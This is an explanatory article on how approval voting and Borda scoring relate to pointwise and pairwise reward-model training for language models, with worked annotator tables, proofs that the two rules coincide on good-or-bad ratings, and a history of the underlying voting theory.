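# Approval voting and Borda scoring as ways to turn good-or-bad ratings into reward signals

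## What are approval voting and Borda scoring, and how do ratings become rewards?

Approval voting and Borda scoring are two methods from election theory for combining several people's judgments into a single ranking. Under approval voting, each person marks every option as acceptable or unacceptable, and the option with the most approvals comes first. Borda scoring uses each person's preferences to compare every pair of options, and the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons comes first. These methods matter for AI because developers train language models on human judgments, which often conflict. Any training method that turns conflicting judgments into one score per output is a kind of voting rule.

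### One table, two scores

Suppose a language model writes four answers, K, L, M and N, to the same prompt. Five annotators, the people who judge outputs for the developer, label each answer 1 if they find it acceptable and 0 if they do not. Each label is a good-or-bad rating, and the set of outputs that one annotator rates for one prompt is a slate.

| Ratings | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
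| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approvals | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Approval voting uses only the bottom row. Dividing each entry by five gives the approval rate A(x), the share of annotators who rate output x acceptable. The rates are 0.8 for K, 0.6 for L, 0.4 for M and 0.2 for N.

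The Borda score compares outputs in pairs. It assumes that the annotator for each row prefers any output they marked 1 to any they marked 0, and is indifferent between outputs with the same mark. An output earns one point for each other output it beats and half a point for each it ties. Annotator 1 puts K above N and level with L and M, so K earns 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points from that row. Annotator 3 has greater strictness (a higher bar for calling an output acceptable) and approves only K. K earns 3 points from that row, and the other three outputs earn 1 point each from their ties with one another.

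| Borda points | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Annotator 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Annotator 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Each output is compared with the three others in each of five rows, for a total of 15 comparisons. Dividing an output's total by 15 gives its Borda score, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers that output to a randomly drawn alternative, with a tie counting as half a win. K scores 0.70, L 0.57, M 0.43 and N 0.30. The order is the same as before, but the scores are closer together.

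That calculation makes two assumptions. The first, built into the table of points, is that every annotator is perfectly decisive, where decisiveness is how reliably an annotator picks an output they approve over one they do not. The second is that equal marks mean real indifference. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (2009) also treats all the non-approved options on an approval ballot as tied, and notes that this interpretation fits voters who see only two classes of option. Economists call such preferences dichotomous. A plainer name is two-valued preferences, since the voter sees a good class and a bad class and is indifferent within each.

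### Where the two rules come from

In 1770, the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda objected to electing whoever gets the most votes. As Kellogg School of Management's *Approval Voting* recounts, he pointed out that candidates with similar positions can split a majority's votes, so that someone most voters oppose wins. He proposed having voters rank all the candidates instead. With n candidates, a voter's first choice gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Each ballot therefore gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, so their total score equals the number of votes they would get across head-to-head contests with each rival.

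An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows both ways of computing a Borda score. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates. Seven put B first, nine second and five third, so B gets 3×7 + 2×9 + 1×5 = 44 points. Adding up B's votes in one-on-one contests gives the same total: 13 against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, or 70% of the 63 votes B could have received. B wins under Borda's rule. But C beats every other candidate one on one, including B by 11 votes to 10, and Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet held that such a candidate should win. Voting theorists still disagree about whether Borda or Condorcet was right.

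Good-or-bad ratings produce mostly ties, so Borda scoring needs a rule for tied items. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2015), in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*, define four. If a voter ranks a first, b and c level, and d last, the tied pair could each get the lower of the two scores they occupy (1), the higher (2), or the average (1.5). The fourth rule compresses the whole scale, so that a gets 2 and the pair get 1 each. Averaging is equivalent to giving an item one point for each item it beats and half a point for each it ties, so b gets one point for beating d and half a point for tying c. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) credits the averaged version to Michael Dummett, in 1997. In the first row of the example, averaging gives K, L and M 2 points each, because they share the places worth 3, 2 and 1. Under the lower-score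 rule, Annotator 1's ratings would put K one point above N, while the stricter Annotator 3's would put K three points above N.

Approval voting as a named proposal is much more recent. Robert Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell, suggested it after backing, by his own account, losing candidates in two New York State elections in 1970 and 1971. Brams and Fishburn (1978) gave the method its first extended analysis in *Approval Voting*. Voters may vote for as many candidates as they like, giving each at most one vote and without ranking them. Their leading example was one of Weber's two elections, the 1970 Senate race, which the conservative James Buckley won with 39% while two more liberal candidates split the rest, 37% to 24%. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that Charles Goodell, who came third, would have won under approval voting with about 59%, because supporters of both rivals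 would also have approved of him.

A voter's ranking does not determine their approval ballot, since someone who ranks three candidates may approve one of them or two. An approval ballot fully records a voter's preferences only if those preferences are two-valued, meaning the voter sorts the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each.

### From judgments to rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each output it could write for a prompt, and training on human feedback shifts those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, developers rate them using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This loop repeats too many times for people to rate every response, so developers usually fit a reward model, a second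 model that learns from a limited set of human judgments to give any output x a number, r(x). Later training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher r(x).

There are two main ways to fit one. Pointwise training uses labels on single outputs, so the example table supplies 20 training examples, one for each cell. The usual approach is to treat r(x) as a prediction of the label:

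probability that x gets a 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x)))

Fitting then adjusts the rewards to make the observed ones and zeros as probable as possible. The reward here is a log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which converts a probability p to an unbounded scale. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 1.39, and 0.99 becomes about 4.6.

Pairwise training uses comparisons between two outputs, and it normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards counts:

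probability of preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If two outputs have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. If the reward for x is higher by 1, they prefer x about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), and the fitting procedure chooses the rewards that minimize the total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, presents this as the standard method. Given enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the fitted rewards rank outputs in the same order as Borda scoring, an eighteenth-century election rule.

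The ratings in the example table can also be used for pairwise training. Four outputs make six pairs, so five annotators give 30 comparisons. Eighteen have a winner and 12 are ties, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include as an outcome. One solution is to give half credit by entering each tie twice at half weight, once with each output as the winner.

Not all papers use these terms the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's social chat models, uses "pointwise" for a reward model that scores one response at a time, even though the model is fitted to comparisons. The definitions above depend on the form of the data, so they classify this as pairwise training.

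Once the reward model exists, developers adjust the language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty for the drift, and a number β (beta) sets how weak the penalty is. If the optimisation succeeds completely, the result has a simple form:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(β × r(x))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication, all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the probabilities, but changing the gaps between rewards can change them a lot. If the original model writes L three times as often as K, and K's reward is higher by 1, then with β = 1 the new model writes the two almost equally often. With β = 3, it writes K almost seven times as often as L. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β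 is large, even a small gap in rewards can shift a large amount of probability.

### Where the ones and zeros come from

The most familiar source of good-or-bad ratings is the pair of thumb icons under a chatbot's reply. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also had paid annotators answer set questions about each reply, such as whether it refused a request it should have met. Reviewers who sort outputs into safe and unsafe would produce the same kind of label.

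Real ratings are much sparser than those in the example. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a pointwise reward model on heart reactions to Meta's assistant, which users left on roughly 0.1% of messages. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 explicit dislikes in about 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant, and they observe that users typically deal with only one response at a time. In a table built from such feedback, most rows have only one filled cell and so contain no comparison. In Han and colleagues' data, a 0 means only that the user left no heart, so someone who liked the answer and moved on counts the same as someone who hated it. To get a complete table, in which every annotator rates every output, a developer has to set up a panel for the purpose.

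### Why disagreement makes this voting

Annotator 4 rejected K, which everyone else approved, and was alone in approving N. Annotator 4 may have been careless, or may want something different from an answer. If all five annotators are trying to measure the same quality and sometimes make mistakes, fitting a reward model is ordinary statistics, and averaging cancels the errors. If they want different things, there is no error to cancel, and the reward model has to reduce their conflicting preferences to a single number, r(K). Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modelling then becomes a form of preference aggregation, in which a mechanism that nobody examines fixes the trade-offs. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make much the same criticism of reward models fitted to data from diverse sources.

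A developer who combines people's ratings is using a voting rule, even without having chosen one, and the rule can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Borda's rule puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which compares options in pairs by majority and discards the narrowest majorities when they form a cycle, puts B first.

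Developers also choose the form of the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. They list approval and disapproval votes as options, along with pairwise comparisons, rankings, numerical ratings and free text. Approval votes are natural to give, since a yes or no takes a moment. Unlike rankings, they leave the developer to decide whether to use the ones and zeros directly in pointwise training or convert them into comparisons for pairwise training.

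Whether that decision matters depends on two questions about a complete table of good-or-bad ratings. B(x) is the Borda score of output x, with half credit for ties. The first question is whether A and B always rank outputs the same way, so that A(x) is greater than A(y) exactly when B(x) is greater than B(y), for every pair of outputs and every possible table, however much the annotators disagree. The second is whether pointwise and pairwise training produce the same gap, r(x) − r(y), between any two outputs. Identical rankings do not imply equal gaps, and the policy formula puts the gaps in an exponent, so two reward models that agree on every ranking could still produce language models that behave differently.

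## Which voting rule does each way of training a reward model apply?

Pointwise training ranks outputs by approval rate, so it applies approval voting. Pairwise training with the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by Borda score. Both results assume an ideal case with unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give each output any score, independently of the others. Real training falls short of this, but the ideal case separates the effect of the training objective from the effects of limited data and models.

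### Pointwise training

Take one output x, which a share A of annotators approve. Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that a reward of r predicts a label of 1 with probability σ(r). The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, a measure known as cross-entropy. With unlimited labels, the average penalty for x is

−A log σ(r) − (1 − A) log(1 − σ(r))

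The slope of this expression with respect to r works out to σ(r) − A. It is negative while σ(r) is below A and positive once σ(r) is above A, so the penalty has a single lowest point, where σ(r) = A. Solving for r gives

r(x) = log( A(x) / (1 − A(x)) )

The reward is the log-odds of the approval rate. In the example table, that gives rewards of about 1.39 for K, 0.41 for L, −0.41 for M and −1.39 for N.

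A developer could instead penalise the squared distance between the reward and the label. The average penalty is then A(1 − r)² + (1 − A)r². Its slope is 2(r − A), so the best reward is A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that fitting any numerical scores by squared error gives each output the average of the scores that different people assign it. When the scores are ones and zeros, that average is the approval rate.

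Log-odds rise with A, so both versions rank outputs by approval, however the annotators split. Each output's reward also depends only on its own labels, so deleting N from the example would leave K's reward at 1.39. In pairwise training, deleting an output can change the reward of every other output.

### Pairwise training

For two outputs y and z, let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y, plus half the share who are indifferent. The half credit makes P(y, z) and P(z, y) add up to 1, which the proof relies on. If there are m outputs and the developer compares every pair equally often, the Borda score B(y) is the average of P(y, z) over the m − 1 other outputs.

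Each pair adds a penalty of the same form as before, with P(y, z) in place of A and the difference r(y) − r(z) in place of r. Its slope with respect to r(y) is therefore σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the best-fitting rewards, the slopes from all of y's pairs must add up to zero, which means that

sum over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z ≠ y of P(y, z)

Dividing both sides by m − 1 turns the right-hand side into B(y) and the left-hand side into the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. So the model's predicted average win rate is exactly right for every output, though its predictions for particular pairs may be wrong.

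It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. There is a small obstacle: no output competes against itself, so each one faces a slightly different set of rivals. Adding ½ to both sides removes it, because σ(r(y) − r(y)) = σ(0) = ½. Now define F(t) as the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m outputs, y included. The equation becomes

F(r(y)) = (m − 1) × B(y) + ½

F is the same function for every output, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. So if B(x) is greater than B(y), then F(r(x)) is greater than F(r(y)), and r(x) must be greater than r(y). The same steps work in reverse, so B and r rank the outputs in the same order.

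In the example table, counting each tie as half a win, K wins 0.6 of its comparisons with L, 0.7 with M and 0.8 with N, so its Borda score is 0.70. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.65 for K, 0.21 for L, −0.21 for M and −0.65 for N. Those rewards predict win rates for K of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.79. The first and last are slightly off, but the three average 0.70, the same as K's Borda score.

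The proof doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model accurately describes the annotators, which would require strong assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the model, including that the randomness in people's choices comes from individual biases that follow a standard logistic distribution. Annotators with stable, conflicting views may not fit these assumptions at all, but the fitted rewards still rank outputs by Borda score.

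### Ties

Both modern statements of the theorem use the half-credit convention. Siththaranjan and colleagues include it in their definition of a comparison, and Halpern and colleagues add it in a footnote for cases where ties are possible. Half credit also ranks outputs the same way as an older definition. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* scores an option by its wins minus its losses across all comparisons, for rankings with or without ties. Half-credit points always equal half of that margin plus a constant. In the example, K has 8 wins, 2 losses and 5 ties, so its margin is 6 and its half-credit score is 10.5 points.

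Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that counting a tie as half a win and half a loss violates the model's own assumptions, though it can work well if the goal is only to estimate how strong each competitor is. They also describe Davidson's 1970 model, which treats a tie as a third outcome and adds a parameter for how common ties are. Its best fit makes each competitor's expected points equal its actual points, with half a point for a tie. Expected points rise with strength in this model too, so by the argument above, it also ranks competitors by half-credit Borda score when every pair meets equally often.

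*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies these methods to data with the same structure as good-or-bad ratings. Each language model's answer to a question is marked right or wrong, and two models tie when their marks match. The paper's software includes Bradley–Terry and Davidson's model among its ranking methods. A developer who discards the ties changes P(y, z), and the theorem then applies to a different score.

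### When the theorem applies

Some data have no finite best-fitting rewards. If one group of outputs wins every comparison against the rest, raising the whole group's rewards always improves the fit, so the rewards grow without limit. Butler and Whelan credit Lester Ford with showing in 1957 that a finite solution always exists otherwise. With complete good-or-bad ratings and half credit for ties, the rewards grow without limit only if every annotator approves everything in the winning group and rejects everything else. Pointwise training with cross-entropy gives infinite rewards in much less extreme cases. If Annotator 4 had approved K, K's approval rate would be 1 and its log-odds infinite, while its Bradley–Terry reward would stay finite.

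The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the penalised problem always has exactly one solution, which still ranks by Borda score. In the proof above, the penalty adds a positive multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side. This term also increases with r(y), so the last step still holds.

A more practical worry is that a Borda score depends on how the developer draws the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any distribution, provided both outputs in a pair are drawn from it independently. If the distribution favours long answers, the score gives more weight to beating long answers. With more irregular sampling, F is no longer the same function for every output. Each output's predicted wins still match its actual wins, but an output compared mostly with weak rivals can win often without receiving a high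 reward. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, warns that annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs.

The theorem also assumes that each output's reward can be adjusted independently. A real reward model computes all its rewards from shared parameters, which can change the ranking.

### From a chess tournament to language models

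The proof's main equation comes from chess. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating tournament players in 1929 and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. He gave each player a positive strength and set a player's chance of winning a game equal to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Replacing each strength with exp(r) gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

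*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) credits Zermelo with an algorithm for computing the strengths. The algorithm starts with any convenient values and repeatedly corrects them. In each round, a player's new strength is their number of wins divided by a sum over the games they played, where each game adds 1 over the two players' combined current strength. The strengths stop changing when predicted wins equal actual wins. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the condition under which this always works, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every competitor to every other. This is the same as Ford's requirement.

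When all chess players play each other equally often, a player's total points, counting a draw as half a point, differ from a Borda score only in scale. Zermelo's strengths then rank the players in the same order as their point totals. Zermelo's method is more useful when some games are missing, because it accounts for which opponents each player faced.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model that now carries their names in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation from Zermelo through Bradley and Terry, Ford in 1957, Henry Daniels in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of these earlier authors assumed that the comparisons followed the model, which makes the result much less interesting for a divided group of annotators, whose choices may not follow it. The link to elections came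 later, when *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) used Zermelo's method to convert election results into ratings. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), stated the result in the form that Halpern and colleagues consider closest to their own theorem.

In work on language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pairwise training averages over all hidden context by Borda's rule. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a person's judgment but that the reward model never sees, such as the annotator's identity, or the instruction the annotator was following when a developer pools comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harm. The result has since become a standard reference point. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting rules in machine learning,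 An and Du (2026) single out Borda as the rule that preference training applies even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

A similar theorem applies to direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It shows that a response with a higher Borda score gets a larger relative boost in probability. Some later accounts overstate this result. The chapter *Aggregation*, for example, says that the method raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but doubling the score does not necessarily double the boost.

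### What Borda's rule does with disagreement

Under Borda's rule, an option can lose even when a majority ranks it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two put red first, green second and blue last. The other three put blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so pairwise training gives red the highest reward even though three of the five people like blue best.

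A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that about 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% do. Red gets a higher reward than blue because it beats green unanimously. Without green, blue would get the higher reward, because it beats red by three votes to two.

Whether this is a fault depends on what a developer wants. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda's rule favours outputs that nearly everyone finds a reasonable choice. Red, for example, is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard criticism that the rule can reward bland outputs over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

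Many developers unknowingly switch to another rule before training starts. They collect several judgments on each pair, keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it would come first. Its wins would also look unanimous, so the fitted rewards would grow without limit unless training penalized large ones.

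Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who know the rule can exploit it. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

### Borda scores and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues used an artificial problem to test whether the learned reward tracks average utility, meaning how much an output is worth to people on average. The outputs are numbers from 0 to 1. An output *a* below 0.8 is worth *a* to everyone. An output *a* of 0.8 or more is worth either 2*a* or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average utility is therefore *a* in both ranges, and the best output on average is 1.

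The Borda scores instead climb steadily to 0.9 just below the threshold, because outputs there beat nearly every other safe output and beat the risky outputs half the time. At 0.8 the score drops to 0.45, and it recovers only to 0.55 at the top of the range. A risky output loses to every safe output in half of all cases, and the size of its payoff in the other half makes no difference. The output with the highest average utility therefore has the same Borda score as a safe output worth 0.45.

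When the researchers trained a reward model on comparisons from this problem, its rewards closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility. The theorem already predicts this for ideal training, and the experiment adds evidence that ordinary training can come close to the ideal. That evidence covers only outputs described by a single number, which are far simpler than text.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, average utility and Borda score rank outputs identically if the variation between people is independent across outputs and has the same distribution for every output. The artificial problem doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because the variation suddenly becomes large at 0.8.

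Pairwise training can fail to rank outputs by their average value even when a majority prefers the output with the higher average in every pair. In another of their examples, 60% of people value output a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. In the pairwise comparisons, 60% choose a over b, 60% choose a over c, and 90% choose b over c. But b wins an average of 65% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so pairwise training ranks b first.

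Replacing Borda's rule wouldn't solve the problem, because comparisons don't contain the necessary information. The proof needs only two outputs and two equally large groups. Suppose that a is worth 0 to everybody, and consider two possible populations:

| Value of b | To one half | To the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 |

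In both populations, half the people prefer b and half prefer a, so the two cannot be distinguished with any amount of comparison data. Any fixed method must therefore give the same answer for both. But b is better on average in the first population and a is better on average in the second, so that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Halpern and colleagues extend this to people who choose with some randomness. Populations with different average utilities can produce the same win rates unless the chance of choosing an output rises linearly with its advantage in utility.

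The Borda winner can be much worse than the best output. Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz and colleagues, which assumes that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number η (eta) that sets how decisive they are. When η is large, the best output is worth, in the worst case, at least about η times as much on average as the Borda winner. Collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can help, because under some assumptions about how people's preferences vary, two are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population and one is not.

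Good-or-bad ratings don't supply the missing information either, because a label records only which side of an annotator's threshold an output falls on, not how far from it. If annotators approve b whenever it is worth more than 0 to them, half of each population approves it, and pointwise training gives it the same reward in both. The approval rate ranks outputs by average utility if each annotator values all acceptable outputs equally and all unacceptable outputs equally, and the difference between the two values is the same for every annotator.

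## When do approval voting and Borda scoring rank outputs identically?

Approval voting and Borda scoring rank outputs identically when every annotator rates every output good or bad, each comparison follows from those ratings, and ties count as half a win. The Borda score then rises linearly with the approval rate, so in the ideal case pointwise and pairwise training put outputs in the same order. This holds regardless of how much the annotators agree.

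### The proof

Take one annotator who rates m outputs and approves k of them. An approved output beats the m − k rejected outputs and ties with the other k − 1 approved ones, so it earns

(m − k) + (k − 1)/2 points

A rejected output beats nothing and ties with the other m − k − 1 rejected ones, so it earns

(m − k − 1)/2 points

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves m/2, which doesn't depend on k, the number of approvals. If the annotator approves one more output, every output that was already approved loses half a point because one of its wins becomes a tie. Every output that remains rejected also loses half a point because one of its ties becomes a loss, so the gap between the two groups stays the same.

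Now add up the points from all the annotators. Each output gets at least the rejected amount from everyone, plus m/2 for each approval:

Borda points of x = C + (m/2) × approvals of x

C is the sum of (m − k − 1)/2 over the annotators. It depends on how many outputs each annotator approved but is the same for every output, so it can't affect the order. In the example table of K, L, M and N, the five annotators contribute 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to C, for a total of 2.5. Each approval adds 2 points. K has four approvals, so its score is 4 × 2 + 2.5 = 10.5, which matches the earlier count.

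The same result holds for a whole population of annotators, and this version shows more clearly why disagreement doesn't matter. Write a(x) for one annotator's label for x. The credit that x earns against y from this annotator is ½ + (a(x) − a(y))/2, which equals 1 if only x has approval, 0 if only y has it, and ½ if the labels match. Averaging over annotators turns each label into an approval rate:

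P(x, y) = ½ + (A(x) − A(y))/2

Averaging again, this time over the alternatives y, gives the Borda score:

B(x) = ½ + (A(x) − average A)/2

This formula draws the alternatives from the whole set, including x. Excluding x multiplies each score's distance from ½ by m/(m − 1), which raises K from 0.65 to the 0.70 given in the first section. The factor is the same for every output, so the ranking doesn't change.

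These formulas use only averages. Suppose that half the annotators approve x and half approve y. P(x, y) is ½ whether the same half approves both, so that every comparison is a tie, or each annotator approves exactly one, so that every comparison has a winner.

### Annotators with very different standards

In the constructed example below, four annotators rate five outputs. One annotator approves only one output, and another approves four. The table shows the Borda points that each annotator's ratings produce.

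| Outputs the annotator approves | E | F | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| E, F, G, H | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| E, J | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| E, F, G | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total points | 10.5 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Approvals | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

J ties with F and G, which also have two approvals, even though the strictest annotator gives J 4 points, more than any output gets from anyone else. That annotator gives every other output 1.5 points, so J leads by 2.5. The most lenient annotator gives each of the other four outputs 2.5 points more than J. The two annotators cancel out, because their points add up to 4 for every output.

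Half-credit Borda scoring gives no extra weight to approval from someone who rarely approves anything, although a developer might feel that such approval deserves it. Some other ways of scoring ties do give it extra weight.

### What voting theorists have proved

Economists have known this since at least 2004, when Vorsatz's *Scoring Rules on Dichotomous Preferences* showed that the Borda count coincides with approval voting if all voters have two-valued preferences.

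*A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2024) gives a more general explanation, based on a single rule that scores each option by its net wins (wins minus losses). This rule is Borda's when every voter submits a strict ranking, and approval voting when every voter submits two-valued preferences. It also reduces to ordinary one-vote elections when each voter approves exactly one option.

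In a table of good-or-bad ratings, an output's net wins equal m times its approvals, minus the total approvals in the table. For K, that is 4 × 4 − 10 = 6, the same margin we got by counting its wins and losses.

Bubboloni and Gori then ask which rules satisfy three requirements. Neutrality means that renaming the options makes no difference. Consistency means that if two separate groups of voters choose some of the same winners, the combined group chooses exactly those shared winners. Cancellation means that if every pair of options is tied head to head, all the options win. On any set of ballots that meets some mild technical conditions, only three rules qualify: the net-wins rule, its reverse (which elects the option with the worst score), and a rule under which all the options always tie. Requiring that the winners be the voter's favourites when there is only one voter excludes the last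 two.

Peyton Young's 1974 characterisation of Borda's rule and Fishburn's 1979 characterisation of approval voting both follow from this theorem. Fishburn stated cancellation differently, requiring all options to tie whenever they have the same number of approvals. Bubboloni and Gori prove that his version and Young's are equivalent on two-valued preferences, because the difference between two options' approval counts equals their head-to-head margin. Young's argument for using Borda's rule on rankings is therefore also an argument for using approval voting on good-or-bad ratings.

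Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, collect eight characterisations of approval voting. They derive all eight from the theorem that approval voting is the only rule that satisfies consistency, the single-voter requirement, and a condition they call disjoint equality. Disjoint equality requires that, for two voters who approve no option in common, every option that either of them approves ties for first place.

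The strictest and most lenient annotators in the table above are such a pair. Together they approve each of the five outputs exactly once, so disjoint equality requires a five-way tie, which both approval voting and half-credit Borda scoring produce. If each annotator instead had one vote to split evenly among the outputs they approve, J would win with a whole vote, and the other four would get a quarter each. Disjoint equality therefore rules out giving more weight to approvals from strict annotators. A developer who wants that weighting has to give up one of the three conditions, most obviously disjoint equality.

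The other characterisations replace disjoint equality with different properties, including agreement with majority opinion, resistance to duplicated options, and stability when inferior options are removed. Half-credit Borda scoring has all of these properties on complete good-or-bad ratings, because it is then the same rule as approval voting, but it lacks several of them on full rankings.

### Majority contests

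Output x beats y in a majority contest when more annotators prefer x to y than prefer y to x. This happens exactly when A(x) is greater than A(y), by the formula for P(x, y). Majority preferences therefore can't form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, because x's approval rate would have to be higher than itself.

Maniquet and Mongin (2011), in *Some Aggregative Theory of Dichotomous Evaluations*, trace this result to Ken-Ichi Inada, who showed in the 1960s that with two-valued preferences at least one option never loses a majority contest. They credit Brams and Fishburn with then showing that approval voting elects exactly the options that never lose. Borda and Condorcet disagreed about cases in which the option with the most points loses a majority contest, which cannot happen with complete good-or-bad ratings.

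An undefeated option may still be hard to identify if there are too many options to list. Boehmer and Dierking (2026), in *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings*, study votes over all the possible ways to pair up the points of a network. They call it trivial that an undefeated option exists under approval-based preferences, but prove that checking whether a given pairing is undefeated is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

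Well-behaved majorities also provide a way around Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required the group to prefer x to y whenever everyone does, and the group's order of x and y to depend only on how individuals order those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail, meets both requirements. If preferences are two-valued, approval voting meets both without a dictator. In *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Maniquet and Mongin (2014) prove that it is the only method that also treats voters equally and leaves the group indifferent between two options whenever every voter is.

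This works only if the group's ranking can have more than two levels. Maniquet and Mongin show that if the group must also sort options into good and bad, dictatorship is again the only method that meets Arrow's two demands. For example, a rule might call the most-approved options good and all the others bad. If one voter approves only x and another approves only z, then x and z are good and y is bad, so the group puts x above y. If the first voter then approves z as well, z wins alone and x joins y in the bad class, although neither voter has changed their opinion of x or y.

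*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker, 2014) uses axioms like Young's to derive a different way to reach a group verdict, the mean rule, which approves every option with an above-average approval rate. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* studies the counterpart for rankings, which approves every option with an above-average Borda score. With good-or-bad ratings, the two rules approve the same outputs, because B(x) is above ½ exactly when A(x) is above the average. The verdict on an output still depends on the rest of the slate. If the average approval rate is 95%, an output that 90% of annotators approve is classed as bad.

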